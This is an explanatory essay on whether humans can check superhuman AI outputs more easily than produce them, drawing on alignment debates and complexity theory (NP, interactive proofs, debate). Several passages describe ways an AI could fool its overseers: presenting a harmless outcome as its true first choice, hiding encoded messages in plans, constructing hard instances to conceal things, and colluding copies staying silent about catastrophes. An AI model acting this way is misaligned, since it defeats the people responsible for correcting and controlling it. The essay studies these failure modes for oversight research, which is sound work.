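# Whether checking a superhuman system's outcomes is easier than producing them

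## The claim and the decision it is meant to support

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. A common claim in the field is that verification is easier than generation, meaning that people can judge an answer, a design or a plan with less effort and ability than they would need to produce it. Computer science has a precise relative of this idea in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The claim matters to alignment researchers because developers may build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and before such a system runs freely, somebody has to decide whether the goal it will pursue is safe. How well people can make that decision depends a good deal on how well they can check things they could not have produced themselves.

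### Testing an objective with weaker optimizers

In this literature, an objective is the goal or score that a system's builders set it to maximize, and an optimizer is a system that searches for options that score high on the objective. Suppose a team has written an objective for a system much stronger than any it can run today. The team can test the objective only on the weaker optimizers it has. Their results may look sensible because sensible options are the highest-scoring ones they can find. A stronger optimizer searches more options, or searches better, and may find an exploit, which is an outcome that scores high but fails to do what the designers wanted.

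Suppose one option in a million is an exploit, every exploit outscores every honest option, and an optimizer draws options at random and keeps the best. An optimizer that draws 1,000 options finds an exploit in about one run in a thousand, while one that draws ten million finds an exploit in more than 99.99 percent of its runs. Under these assumptions, a tester could find an exploit about as reliably by running the weaker optimizer many thousands of times. Real cases are probably harder, since some exploits need a technology or a chain of reasoning that the weaker system cannot produce in any number of runs.

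There is also reason to expect the best-scoring option to be strange. In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave that name to the tendency of the highest-scoring outcome to lie at an extreme the designers never pictured. His example is an early proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile. A weak system can increase the number of smiles only by pleasing people. Yudkowsky replied that a strong one could fill space with molecule-sized smiley faces, because making each smile tiny allows the most smiles. The goal did not limit their size, and maximizing one feature of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extremes.

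Forbidding one extreme may only lead the system to another. In another of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It stays within the limit by building helper machines, which build more helpers, and the workplace floods again. These cases are imagined, and Yudkowsky presents the idea that such problems resist patches as a hypothesis. But it would explain why a clean record with weak optimizers is such uncertain evidence, because the tests never reached the options that would cause trouble.

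People who otherwise disagree share much of this view. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that problems which appear at dangerous levels of intelligence may not appear at safe ones. Taylor et al. (2016) wanted researchers to regard any alignment method as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system failing to think of some strategy. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long disputed Yudkowsky's pessimism, grants in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there is probably no physically implemented reward function that people would be happy to see an arbitrarily smart AI optimize as hard as possible.

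Christiano disagrees about how big the leap has to be. He expects developers to keep training systems as their abilities gradually rise, so they won't need a single jump from weak to strong. He is most hopeful about reward functions that get smarter alongside the system in training. That would shrink the gap between the optimizers a team has tested and the one it is about to build, but some gap would remain at every step, and somebody would still have to judge what the newest system finds.

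### Letting the strong system show what it would do

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives an example of why testers fail to picture exploits. Someone who wants to get a neighbour's aged mother out of a burning building does not think of blowing the building up, although an explosion would get her out, because people do not consider plans they would hate. But anyone who saw that plan written down would reject it at once. The proposed remedy relies on this difference between imagining a bad outcome and recognizing one. The strong system does the searching and describes or displays what it would bring about, and people judge that. Testers then no longer need to guess what a better optimizer might find.

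In this debate, generation means producing an outcome, plan, proof or program that has some wanted property. Verification, or checking, means deciding whether a given one has it. A witness is evidence that makes a claim quick to check. For example, a correctly filled sudoku grid is a witness for the claim that the puzzle has a solution. The prover is the strong party that argues for a claim and that nobody has reason to trust. The verifier is the weak but trusted party that accepts or rejects the claim. Writers often call the verifier the judge when it is a person or a weaker model reviewing someone's work.

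Jan Leike and Christiano are two of the best-known defenders of the claim. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike called it a very general principle and gave it as one reason for having AI systems do alignment research that people then evaluate. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development, though he added that his central hopes do not rest on this. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took nearly the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), arguing that people who delegate work routinely fail to notice what is wrong with what they get back. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky denies that people can inspect a much smarter system's output and determine whether its consequences will be good.

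### Four readings of one slogan

Part of the disagreement comes from the slogan itself, which can mean at least four different things:

1. Relative: checking an output costs less than producing it.
2. Absolute: the people who have to do the checking can afford it, in time, money and skill.
3. Adversarial: the check still works on outputs that a search has selected for passing it.
4. Universal: checking can show that no bad outcome exists anywhere in some range of possibilities.

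Most of the familiar examples support only the relative reading. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points to sudoku puzzles and to a large website that takes engineers years to write, though any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Wei also says that the ratio of checking effort to producing effort varies. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. People can improve the ratio with advance work, such as writing an answer key or a good set of test cases, but nobody has the answer key for the tasks that matter most here.

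A burrito can illustrate the other readings of the claim. The example comes from a 2016 argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky about how to get an AI system to make a burrito without botulinum toxin in it. Suppose a food company spends a year developing a new burrito, and a laboratory can test a finished one for the toxin in a few days. Checking then takes far less time than producing, but a customer at the counter has no laboratory and can't do the check. A cheap and accurate test strip would let the customer catch the accidents of ordinary cooks. But a producer who profits from some toxic ingredient, and who tries recipe after recipe until one passes, will settle on a poison that the strip does not detect, even though the strip is still cheap. If the strip could detect every poison, it would show that the burrito on the plate is free of poison, but not whether the kitchen will ever serve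 a bad one.

Checking can also be feasible when it takes more resources per item than production does. Christiano (2016) proposed a judge modestly more powerful than the producer, working on a random sample. If the judge examines one burrito in a hundred, it can spend 50 times the producer's resources on each and still use only half as much in total. Here the relative reading fails badly and the absolute one holds. The proposal was about training, where occasional verdicts may be enough to teach a system what to make. It would do little to protect a person who eats one of the unchecked burritos. Christiano thought a modest advantage for the judge would probably suffice but was "certainly not sure", and he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets such a judge win.

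Before Christiano proposed the stronger judge in the same exchange, Yudkowsky had raised a worry that belongs to the adversarial reading. He asked whether the imagined burrito-rating machine in Christiano's opening post was supposed to guard against poisons its builders did not know about, and against a system that seizes control of the channel through which the ratings arrive. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* applies the same worry to whole futures. People who inspect a proposed future must use criteria far simpler than the future itself, so terrible futures can satisfy every criterion. A malicious designer could construct such a future, but a wide enough search for passing futures would cover them even without malice.

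This makes it hard to treat the adversarial reading as a special case. Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI on it. If so, developers will tend to train systems against whatever good checks they have, and the outputs that reach a judge will have been selected for passing those checks.

The most useful reply to this worry is in the discussion under Wentworth's earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. One commenter observed that a judge need not rule on every difficult case. If the order was for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and the pile measures 6.0000001 inches, the judge can ask for a taller one. The answer was that an adversary looks for cases that fool the judge, and a fooled judge sees no reason to send anything back. Both points seem right. The freedom to refuse is valuable because it protects against the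 many outputs that are visibly hard to check, but it doesn't prevent false acceptance, where a bad output looks fine.

### What exactly people would be checking

The difficulty of checking also depends on whether the judge is evaluating a single outcome, a plan, a flaw that someone has pointed out, or the objective itself.

Someone judging an outcome has to decide whether a state of affairs is good, but someone judging a plan must first work out what a series of actions would lead to. Yudkowsky's objections in the MIRI essay are strongest for plans, because the actions take effect in a world that nobody fully understands, and a plan worth having from a smarter system will use facts that people lack. He goes further and says that an AI whose action sequences people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than humans in that domain. This looks too strong as a general rule, since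 a chess player can follow a forced mate to the end without having been able to find it, but it is much more plausible for a plan that depends on unknown biology. If people are shown the outcome instead of the plan, they no longer have to predict what would happen, but they have to rely on the system's own account of it.

The claim is strongest when someone has already pointed out the flaw to be checked. Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, imagines a language model that writes an entire code base, too large for people to review reliably, and another model that points to possible bugs. Deciding whether a suspicious line really is a bug is much easier than finding the line. The pointer to the bug is a witness, so the judge doesn't have to do the search. But the judge learns only about the bug that was reported. As another commenter on Wentworth's post objected, people can confirm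 and repair one reported problem after another and still have no grounds for believing an AI that tells them none are left. The sudoku puzzle has the same asymmetry, since one correctly filled grid proves that a solution exists but no single grid can prove that there is none.

An objective is harder to judge than any of these because it scores every outcome that any optimizer might ever reach. Calling it safe is a claim about all the outcomes it favours. One terrible outcome at the top of the ranking refutes that claim, so inspecting outcomes is a good way to reject objectives. But approving of the outcomes seen so far does not show that an objective is safe. People who watched a weak system earn smiles by being helpful would approve of each outcome they saw. An objective that tracked human happiness would have produced the same outcomes, so they could not tell from the sample whether the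 system was pursuing happiness or only smiles.

Larger samples help within limits. If people examine a random sample of 300 of one system's outcomes in one kind of situation and approve them all, they can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about one in a hundred of its outcomes in such situations is bad. This assumes that they would have recognized a bad outcome. The bound also doesn't cover a stronger optimizer with the same objective, because that optimizer chooses from a different set of options.

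How strong the claim must be depends greatly on the decision it supports. A team might ask judges to approve one outcome at a time, with the system waiting for a verdict before it acts. The judges then need a check that is practical to repeat for every outcome and reliable even against outputs selected to pass it, but they don't have to judge the objective itself. If the team instead wants the system to pursue an objective without further review, the judges are answering for outcomes they haven't been shown, including those that only a later, stronger system will find.

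## Satisfying assignments, halting programs and the class NP

People who say that verification is easier than generation often have in mind complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The theory's exact claim about finding and checking solutions is much narrower than that general statement.

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given kind, such as whether a number is prime. Each input is called an instance. Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* informally defines P as the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves within a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which grows faster than any polynomial, is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Theorists therefore treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "fast enough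 to be practical".

NP contains the decision problems in which every yes-instance has a short witness that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In co-NP, every no-instance has such a witness. Both classes contain all of P, because an algorithm that can solve a problem in polynomial time doesn't need a witness to check the answer. Whether NP contains anything outside P is a famous open question, though most theorists think it does. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Scott Aaronson informally describes the question as whether there are problems for which no method is much better than brute-force search, which tries the possibilities one by one.

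### Finding an assignment and checking one

The standard example is satisfiability. A formula might have 100 variables, each true or false, and 430 clauses with three parts each, such as "x₄ is true, or x₁₇ is false, or x₆₀ is true". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes at least one part of every clause correct. There are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But checking a proposed assignment takes at most three lookups per clause, or 1,290 in total, which a patient person could do in an afternoon.

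The University at Buffalo's *CSE396 Lecture Thu. 5/6* uses satisfiability to teach how to recognize membership in NP. A satisfying assignment can't be longer than the formula and is quick to check, but finding one among n variables takes up to 2ⁿ tries if there is no better method than trying them all. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

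Strictly speaking, P and NP concern deciding whether an assignment exists, while generation means finding one. The difference matters little for satisfiability, because a fast way to decide also gives a fast way to find a solution. Somebody could set x₁ to true, test whether the rest of the formula still has a solution, switch x₁ to false if it doesn't, and go on to x₂. For a solvable formula with 100 variables, this would find a solution after 100 tests.

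It is much harder to convince a checker that no assignment works, since an assignment that fails rules out only itself. No known kind of witness is comparably short for every unsatisfiable formula, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Some unsatisfiable formulas do have a short witness. For example, a formula might contain eight clauses about x₁, x₂ and x₃, each forbidding a different one of the eight ways to set those variables. A checker who reads those eight clauses can rule out all 10³⁰ assignments at once, but other unsatisfiable formulas contain no such group.

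Random sampling is as poor a substitute here as it was for rare exploits. If exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, a billion random tries have about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of finding it.

### What could serve as a witness about an objective

An objective gives each outcome x a score S(x), and the future system will try to reach some score t. The objective permits a catastrophe if some catastrophic outcome x has S(x) ≥ t. That outcome is the witness. Somebody computes its score, and people look at it, confirm that it is a catastrophe and rule out the objective. This works only if the outcome's description is short enough to study and people can recognize the catastrophe from it. Yudkowsky's exploding building meets both conditions, but a future whose horror becomes apparent only after a century may meet neither.

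"This objective permits no catastrophe" means that every outcome x either scores below t or is not a catastrophe. This claim has no evident witness, because finding one safe outcome doesn't rule out a catastrophe among the others, just as one failed assignment doesn't show that a formula is unsatisfiable. Approving an objective requires establishing this claim, but a single catastrophe that scores at least t is enough to reject the objective. Approving one displayed outcome is a smaller task, closer to the 1,290 lookups, as long as people can evaluate what they are looking at.

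Even then, the display may contain a universal claim that is easy to overlook. Suppose the system shows a pleasant outcome and says it would bring that outcome about because it scores highest. The judges can see that the outcome is pleasant, but not that nothing else scores higher. Claims that combine "there is" with "for every" in this way can belong to higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) places NP and co-NP at its first level. A system that wanted to mislead its judges would not have to disguise a catastrophe if it could pass off a harmless outcome as its real first choice.

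Plans raise a similar difficulty. One commenter on Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* thought that checking whether a plan is free of a secretly encoded, world-ending message is more like a co-NP problem than an NP one. Even when a plan contains no such message, seeing the plan does not make that easy to confirm. The same commenter thought that recognizing the first half of a strategy to take over the world might be closer to PSPACE, a class of problems that need only moderate memory but possibly enormous time. These are analogies, since nobody has defined the problems formally. But they show that checking a single plan can still require ruling out every hidden flaw in it.

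### The halting example and the replies to it

In a 2022 post, Wentworth argued against the step from P and NP to the general slogan. He argued that saying checking is easier than finding in NP only means that checking is easier among problems where checking is easy, which he found much less impressive. He suspected that everyday experience has the same bias. People outsource work whose results they can judge, so when they think about delegation, they think of jobs where judging went well.

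His counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually stops. Writing one that halts is easy, since it can print a word and stop. But halting is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Running a program settles the question only if it stops, and a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

Several commenters thought the comparison unfair because the generator in satisfiability receives a formula that somebody else chose, while the generator in the halting example may choose any program. One commenter suggested asking for all halting programs instead, and said that this is impossible too. That isn't quite right. A computer could run every program in turn, a few steps at a time, and print each one as it halts. Every halting program would eventually appear on the list, but the computer couldn't always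 tell whether a missing program would ever appear. The objection about who chooses is correct in complexity theory, but it has little bearing on AI, because a system that has to submit a safe plan chooses which plan to submit.

The judge, however, can choose what to accept. In the exchange, Christiano advised sending back anything opaque, and this approach can be applied even to the halting problem. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and halts if it finds one. A judge can reject this program without settling whether arithmetic is consistent. A judge that accepted only programs with no loops and no recursive calls would reject many programs that halt, but would never accept one that runs forever. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no checker can classify every program correctly, but a checker can still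 be right about every program it accepts.

Most websites already work this way. As another commenter pointed out, they don't let visitors enter raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. Instead, they offer a simpler formatting language in which visitors can do less damage, but this also prevents visitors from using harmless HTML. Similarly, if judges accept a superhuman system's plans only when they find them transparent, they may reject most of the plans that made the system worth consulting.

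Checkers could recover some of their advantage by requiring the generator to supply a proof. One reply on Wentworth's post held that the halting example goes wrong because the generator offers no support for its claim that its program halts. Whether a program computes a given function is undecidable in general, but checking a formal proof that it does is routine. Semiprimes, which are products of two primes, are a simpler example. Anyone can multiply two enormous primes, but nobody knows a fast general way to recover them from the product. If the person who multiplied them hands over the factors, a stranger can easily check them.

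This depends on the honest party having evidence to hand over. Another example from the thread uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns an input into a scrambled string and that nobody knows how to reverse. Anyone can easily pick a prime and hash it, but the string alone doesn't readily show that the input was prime. The producer can prove it by revealing the prime. But suppose the judge wants a string that does not come from any prime of, say, up to 100 digits. An honest producer who picks a long enough string at random has almost certainly complied but has no known way to prove it, and a dishonest producer can send a hashed prime that looks just the same. The judge would do better to control the process, for instance by requiring the string to be a fixed stretch of the digits of pi. Similarly, an honest planner may have no way to prove that its plan contains no hidden messages.

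The most formal reply concerns the choice of proof system, meaning the rules for what counts as a proof and how to check it. It runs as follows:

1. Fix a decision problem, and take any correct proof system for it.
2. Let A be an algorithm that finds a proof in that system whenever one exists, and reports failure otherwise.
3. Define a new system in which every proof is an empty page, and checking an instance means running A on it and accepting if A finds a proof.
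4. Checking in the new system is then no harder than generating was in the old one.

So for a fixed decision problem and a free choice of proof system, checking never has to be harder than generating. The argument is sound but of limited use, because the checker in step 3 simply repeats the generator's work. If A needs a data centre and a month, so does the check, which doesn't help people who turned to the system because they couldn't do the work themselves. They would also have to trust A, which in the alignment setting is the thing under examination. In terms of the earlier burrito example, the argument establishes the relative reading of the slogan but doesn't address the absolute one. The commenter who gave the argument called this part trivial and said the real content of P ≠ NP is the further claim that some problems have easy checks but no easy way at all to generate proofs.

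Wentworth answered, as with the pile of sand, that an adversary may be picking the instances, so the verifier has to work for any input. How much this matters depends on the check. No adversary can find an assignment that passes all 1,290 lookups without satisfying the formula, and a correct checker of formal proofs accepts only valid proofs, whoever wrote them. These checks are sound, meaning they accept nothing false. Adversarial selection threatens checks without that guarantee, such as human judgment of an informal argument.

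Undecidability therefore isn't the real source of Wentworth's worry. Christiano's side noted that someone could write a program that obviously seems to run forever but secretly halts, and that Rice's theorem has no bearing on such tricks. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what the program computes. How often a trick would get past a careful person, and whether that person would see it once someone pointed it out, are empirical questions. The two sides went on to argue about them in the case of software flaws.

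They also disagreed about how reliable a check has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He thought almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. The reply was that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. That seems fair, since it holds both tasks to the same standard, but it leaves both too hard at that standard.

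The reply on fraud was that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching it. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single miss would do. Suppose a check catches each bad output with 90% probability, independently, and a dishonest system makes 50 attempts. The judges will almost certainly catch at least one attempt, usually the first, and learn that the system is dishonest. But the chance that they catch all 50 is about half of one percent. The check is therefore useful for deciding which systems to stop using, but unsuitable for jobs where a single missed attempt would do irreversible harm.

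### A refrigerator is not a formula

All of this assumes that somebody can state the property to be checked. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one commenter claimed that most real-world problems lie outside NP, and gave the example of a shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values. To treat this as a satisfiability problem, the shopper would have to write a formula that has a solution exactly when a given refrigerator is the best. The commenter had no idea how to do so, even if the formula could include a perfect simulation of the shopper, because what people say they value and what they choose both differ from what they value in the long run.

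A mathematical proof that this refrigerator is best doesn't help either, because it must start from assumptions about the shopper's values. A shopper who can't state those values can't tell correct assumptions from subtly wrong ones, even if they can follow every step of the AI's proof.

Another participant objected that this uses the word "problem" in two senses. Complexity theorists mean a precisely stated computational task, such as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. They generally believe that this task lies outside NP and is hard to verify, yet anyone can describe a slow method for it: try every assignment and keep count. Nobody can describe even a slow method for finding the best refrigerator. If someone could write down a quick way to score refrigerators by the shopper's real values, the problem would become easy, because the shopper could score each one and take the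 highest. The difficulty lies in stating the task, and complexity classes don't apply until someone has stated it.

This correction seems right, and it weakens both the argument from the refrigerator that real-world checking is computationally hard and the argument from satisfiability that it is easy. For objectives, the difficulty is that nobody has formally defined "catastrophe" either. But people can reject a refrigerator that doesn't cool without a complete account of their values. Judging whether an outcome is the best requires considering every alternative and every long-term preference, whereas an outcome can be bad enough to be unacceptable under any plausible account of human values. The claim that people can recognize a witness is therefore most credible for gross failures, and much less credible for an outcome that is somewhat worse than it looks.

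The same commenter gave cases in which the obstacle is a lack of information. In one, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. When it fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector can't tell whether that part was to blame. In another, a reader of a biology paper can look for statistical trickery or clumsy fabrication, but can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is true. More computing power would not help in either case, because someone would have to take the product apart or repeat the experiment.

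### Worst cases and learned knowledge

P versus NP is also a question about worst cases. A problem is in P only if some algorithm solves every instance quickly, so a problem outside P can still be easy nearly every time it comes up. Aaronson, in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, lists as a separate research question whether NP-complete problems are efficiently solvable on average, even if P ≠ NP. Practice gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Richard Lipton (2019), in *code it up*, points to the success of satisfiability solvers on a great many real-world instances, which does not imply that P = NP. For the formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, brute force would take trillions of years, but a modern solver typically takes well under a second, whether it finds a satisfying assignment or shows that none exists.

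This doesn't clearly favor either camp. If ordinary instances are easy to solve, then P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee that checking is much easier than producing on the tasks people actually delegate. But universal claims may be easier to verify than the theory suggests, since solvers do prove that certain formulas have no solution, by exploiting structure that brute force ignores. Similar proofs might be possible for an objective with enough structure, if someone could first write down what counts as a catastrophe.

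Hard cases matter again when an adversary picks the instances. P ≠ NP does not by itself guarantee that anyone can produce hard instances efficiently, but most of modern cryptography assumes that people can. The usual example is multiplying two large primes to get a number that is believed to be hard to factor. If the assumption holds, a system could construct a hard instance to hide something in its output, rather than relying on one arising by chance.

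Lechner and colleagues doubt that advanced AI will be distinguished by its ability to solve such cases. Much of the theory of supervising stronger systems assumes that the AI can solve problems that are computationally out of reach for people. They challenge this assumption with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can efficiently simulate any computer that anyone could physically build, if the model includes quantum computation. A superhuman AI would still be a physical computer, so they argue that it is unlikely to solve worst-case instances of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as anything in NP. The argument also depends on the widely held but unproven belief that quantum computers can't solve such problems efficiently.

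They expect the advantage to come from facts about the universe that AI has learned and people have not. Their example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They suggest that if it appears to solve an NP-hard problem, this is probably because it has learned something about the particular instances that nature produces. The argument is plausible but unproven. It fits the record of satisfiability solvers, which also succeed by exploiting the structure of the instances they are given.

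If they are right, satisfiability is a misleading model of the judge's task. A satisfying assignment is complete evidence because the judge already has the formula to check it against. Learned knowledge can help a system produce such evidence, for example by guiding its search for an assignment. But a system might also recommend a drug because of a pattern it learned from millions of patient records about which molecules damage the liver. The judge can read both the recommendation and the pattern and still have to run a trial or trust the system.

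## Interactive proofs with a person as the verifier

A verifier in NP receives one written witness and checks it. In an interactive proof, the verifier can also question the prover, and it chooses its questions at random so that the prover cannot prepare for them. The verifier must still finish in polynomial time, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) requires such a proof to be complete, meaning that an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability.

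IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. Adi Shamir published a proof in 1992 that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes all of NP and co-NP, so a prover can convince a weak verifier even that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Approving an objective is a claim of the same kind, so the theorem seems encouraging for people who have to check a stronger system.

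### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol, a central part of the proof, shows how questioning can achieve this. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial over all inputs made of 0s and 1s, and the verifier checks the claim without adding up the terms. Take g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Because 101 is prime, the numbers from 0 to 100 then form a finite field, in which the usual rules of algebra hold. On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), g equals 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the true sum is 4. The protocol runs as follows:

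1. The prover states the sum and sends a polynomial in one variable, which should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). An honest prover sends X + 3X = 4X.
2. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the stated sum. For 4X they are 0 and 4.
3. The verifier draws a random number r₁ from 0 to 100, and the prover replies with a second polynomial, which should equal g(r₁, X).
4. The verifier checks that the second polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the first polynomial's value at r₁.
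5. The verifier draws another random number r₂, works out g(r₁, r₂) alone, and accepts if the second polynomial has the same value at r₂.

Both polynomials must have the form a + bX, because neither variable appears in g with a higher power.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 5. The true polynomial, 4X, would fail the check in step 2, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 5X. Two different polynomials of this form agree on at most one of the 101 numbers, and 4X and 5X agree only at 0. If the verifier draws r₁ = 10, the prover has to defend the value 50, when the true value is 40. The honest reply, 10 + 20X, would give 10 + 30 = 40, so the prover might send the false polynomial 10 + 30X, which gives 10 + 40 = 50. If the verifier then draws r₂ = 7, the false polynomial gives 220, which is 18 modulo 101, while g(10, 7) is 150, which is 49, so the verifier rejects.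 The prover escapes only if one of the two draws lands on a number where the false and true polynomials agree, which has a probability of at most 2/101, or just under 2 percent.

The protocol saves no work when there are only four terms to add, but it saves a great deal when there are many variables. The earlier formula has 100 variables and 430 clauses. The clause "x₄ is true, or x₁₇ is false, or x₆₀ is true" becomes 1 − (1 − x₄)·x₁₇·(1 − x₆₀), which is 1 when an assignment satisfies the clause and 0 when it doesn't. Multiplying all 430 such expressions gives a polynomial that is 1 for satisfying assignments and 0 for the rest, so its sum over the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments is the number of solutions. If a prover claims that this number is zero, the verifier can check the claim with 100 rounds of questions and one evaluation of the polynomial. With a prime modulus above 2¹⁰⁰, the verifier accepts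 a false claim with probability below 1 in 10²⁶.

The protocol gives more confidence than testing random assignments could, because two different low-degree polynomials have different values at almost every point of a large field. A single hidden solution therefore changes the answer at almost every point the verifier might check.

The honest prover in this example still has to add up 2¹⁰⁰ terms, which no physical machine could do. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later designed "doubly efficient" proofs for computations that are feasible. The prover runs in polynomial time, and for computations with few sequential steps, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

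### A question that no person can answer

The verifier's last step is to compute g(10, 7), which is easy for someone who has the formula for g. But suppose the values 0, 0, 1 and 3 are scores that a person gives to four possible outcomes, with higher scores for greater harm. Let x₁ be 1 if a city adds a new chemical to its drinking water, and let x₂ be 1 if it closes its testing laboratory. The person can imagine and score each of the four outcomes, but there is no outcome with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 7 for them to judge.

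*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for filling the gap in theory. The formula multiplies every score in the table by a weight that depends on the chosen point, then adds the results. At (10, 7), the scores 1 and 3 get the weights −60 and 70, so the total is −60 + 210 = 150, the same value as before. But because the formula uses every score, computing a single value with 100 yes-or-no features instead of two would require about 10³⁰ verdicts from the person.

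Theorists treat a person in this position as an oracle, a source of answers that the other parties can query but not inspect. A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties have access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. If the oracle's answers are chosen at random and then fixed, then with probability 1 some problems can be solved with polynomial memory and the oracle's help but have no interactive proof with a single prover.

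Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew a heuristic from this. As Chen and colleagues quote it, a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Its stated limits are that it lacks a precise definition of a non-relativizing result and that somebody may yet find a useful exception, which would be welcome because non-relativizing methods are often stronger. It also applies only when the verifier is something like a person. A verifier that is an ordinary program with public code may be able to use the classical methods.

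It is also not enough for a result to relativize. An oracle that everyone can query is a reasonable model of human intuition and its limits, but it leaves out the limits of the AI's own intuition. Those limits matter when a debater can recognize that its opponent's conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step.

### Adding an opponent

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two strong systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. They showed that DEBATE, the class of problems a polynomial-time judge can settle through debate, equals PSPACE. This result relativizes.

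Every problem in PSPACE can be turned into the question of whether a statement of this form is true: there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂, and so on, some condition φ holds. One debater defends the statement and chooses the x's, while the other attacks it and chooses the y's. They take turns until every variable has a value. The judge then evaluates φ once, and the defender wins if it holds. The defender can force a win if the statement is true, and the attacker can force one if it is false. With perfect play, the judge's single evaluation therefore gives the right answer.

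This argument holds however the judge evaluates φ. The debaters choose only 0s and 1s, so if evaluating φ involves asking a person for a verdict, the question describes a possible outcome and the person can answer it. Including a person this way requires a second prover.

Debate gives judges a way to test the claim that an objective permits no catastrophe, which written witnesses could not. One debater makes the claim, and the other tries to name a catastrophic outcome that scores at least t. The judges then have a single outcome to examine. Debate also helps when a harmless outcome is falsely presented as the system's first choice, because an opponent can refute that claim by showing an outcome with a higher score. In both cases the judges rely on the opponent's failure to produce a counterexample, which is good evidence only if the opponent would have found and shown them any that existed.

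Chen and colleagues doubt that people can count on debate, which requires two equally capable systems with the right incentives, at least one of them truthful. They point out that the 2018 paper already made truthfulness depend on a further assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The doubt seems reasonable, since the obvious way to get two equally capable systems is to run two copies of the same one, and if that system is untrustworthy, both copies may keep quiet about the same catastrophe.

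A small example from Lechner and colleagues shows how much depends on the opponent's incentives during training, even when the debaters do not collude. A question has two possible answers, and the proposer chooses between two arguments. One argument makes the judge give the correct answer whatever the opponent replies, while the other lets the opponent determine the verdict. The debaters do not know in advance which answer is true or which argument is decisive.

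An opponent whose only goal is to keep its worst-case number of losses low has no reason to prefer one strategy over another, because a perfect proposer would beat it in every round. Even conceding everything counts as optimal. If the opponent does concede everything, the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the false answer and the indecisive argument. The judge then approves the false answer in every round, and the proposer never has a reason to change it. Lechner and colleagues fix this by counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided, which limits the expected number of mistakes to 1.5. But in another of their examples, even debaters with this better goal can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

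### Spot-checking a million judgments

These assumptions are a reason to do without the opponent, but Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that this is impossible in general. A succinct argument lets a verifier check a computation with far less work than running it would take. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle's answers are random but fixed. They showed that no succinct argument works for every computation that queries a random oracle, even if the verifier may question the prover and the prover has limited computing power.

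Suppose a computation asks a person a million yes-or-no questions and outputs "safe" if the number of yeses is even. A single false reply reverses the output, so a verifier that skips even one question may accept the wrong output. The theorem rules out a method that works for any oracle, but a method might still exploit some pattern in a real person's verdicts, which are not random.

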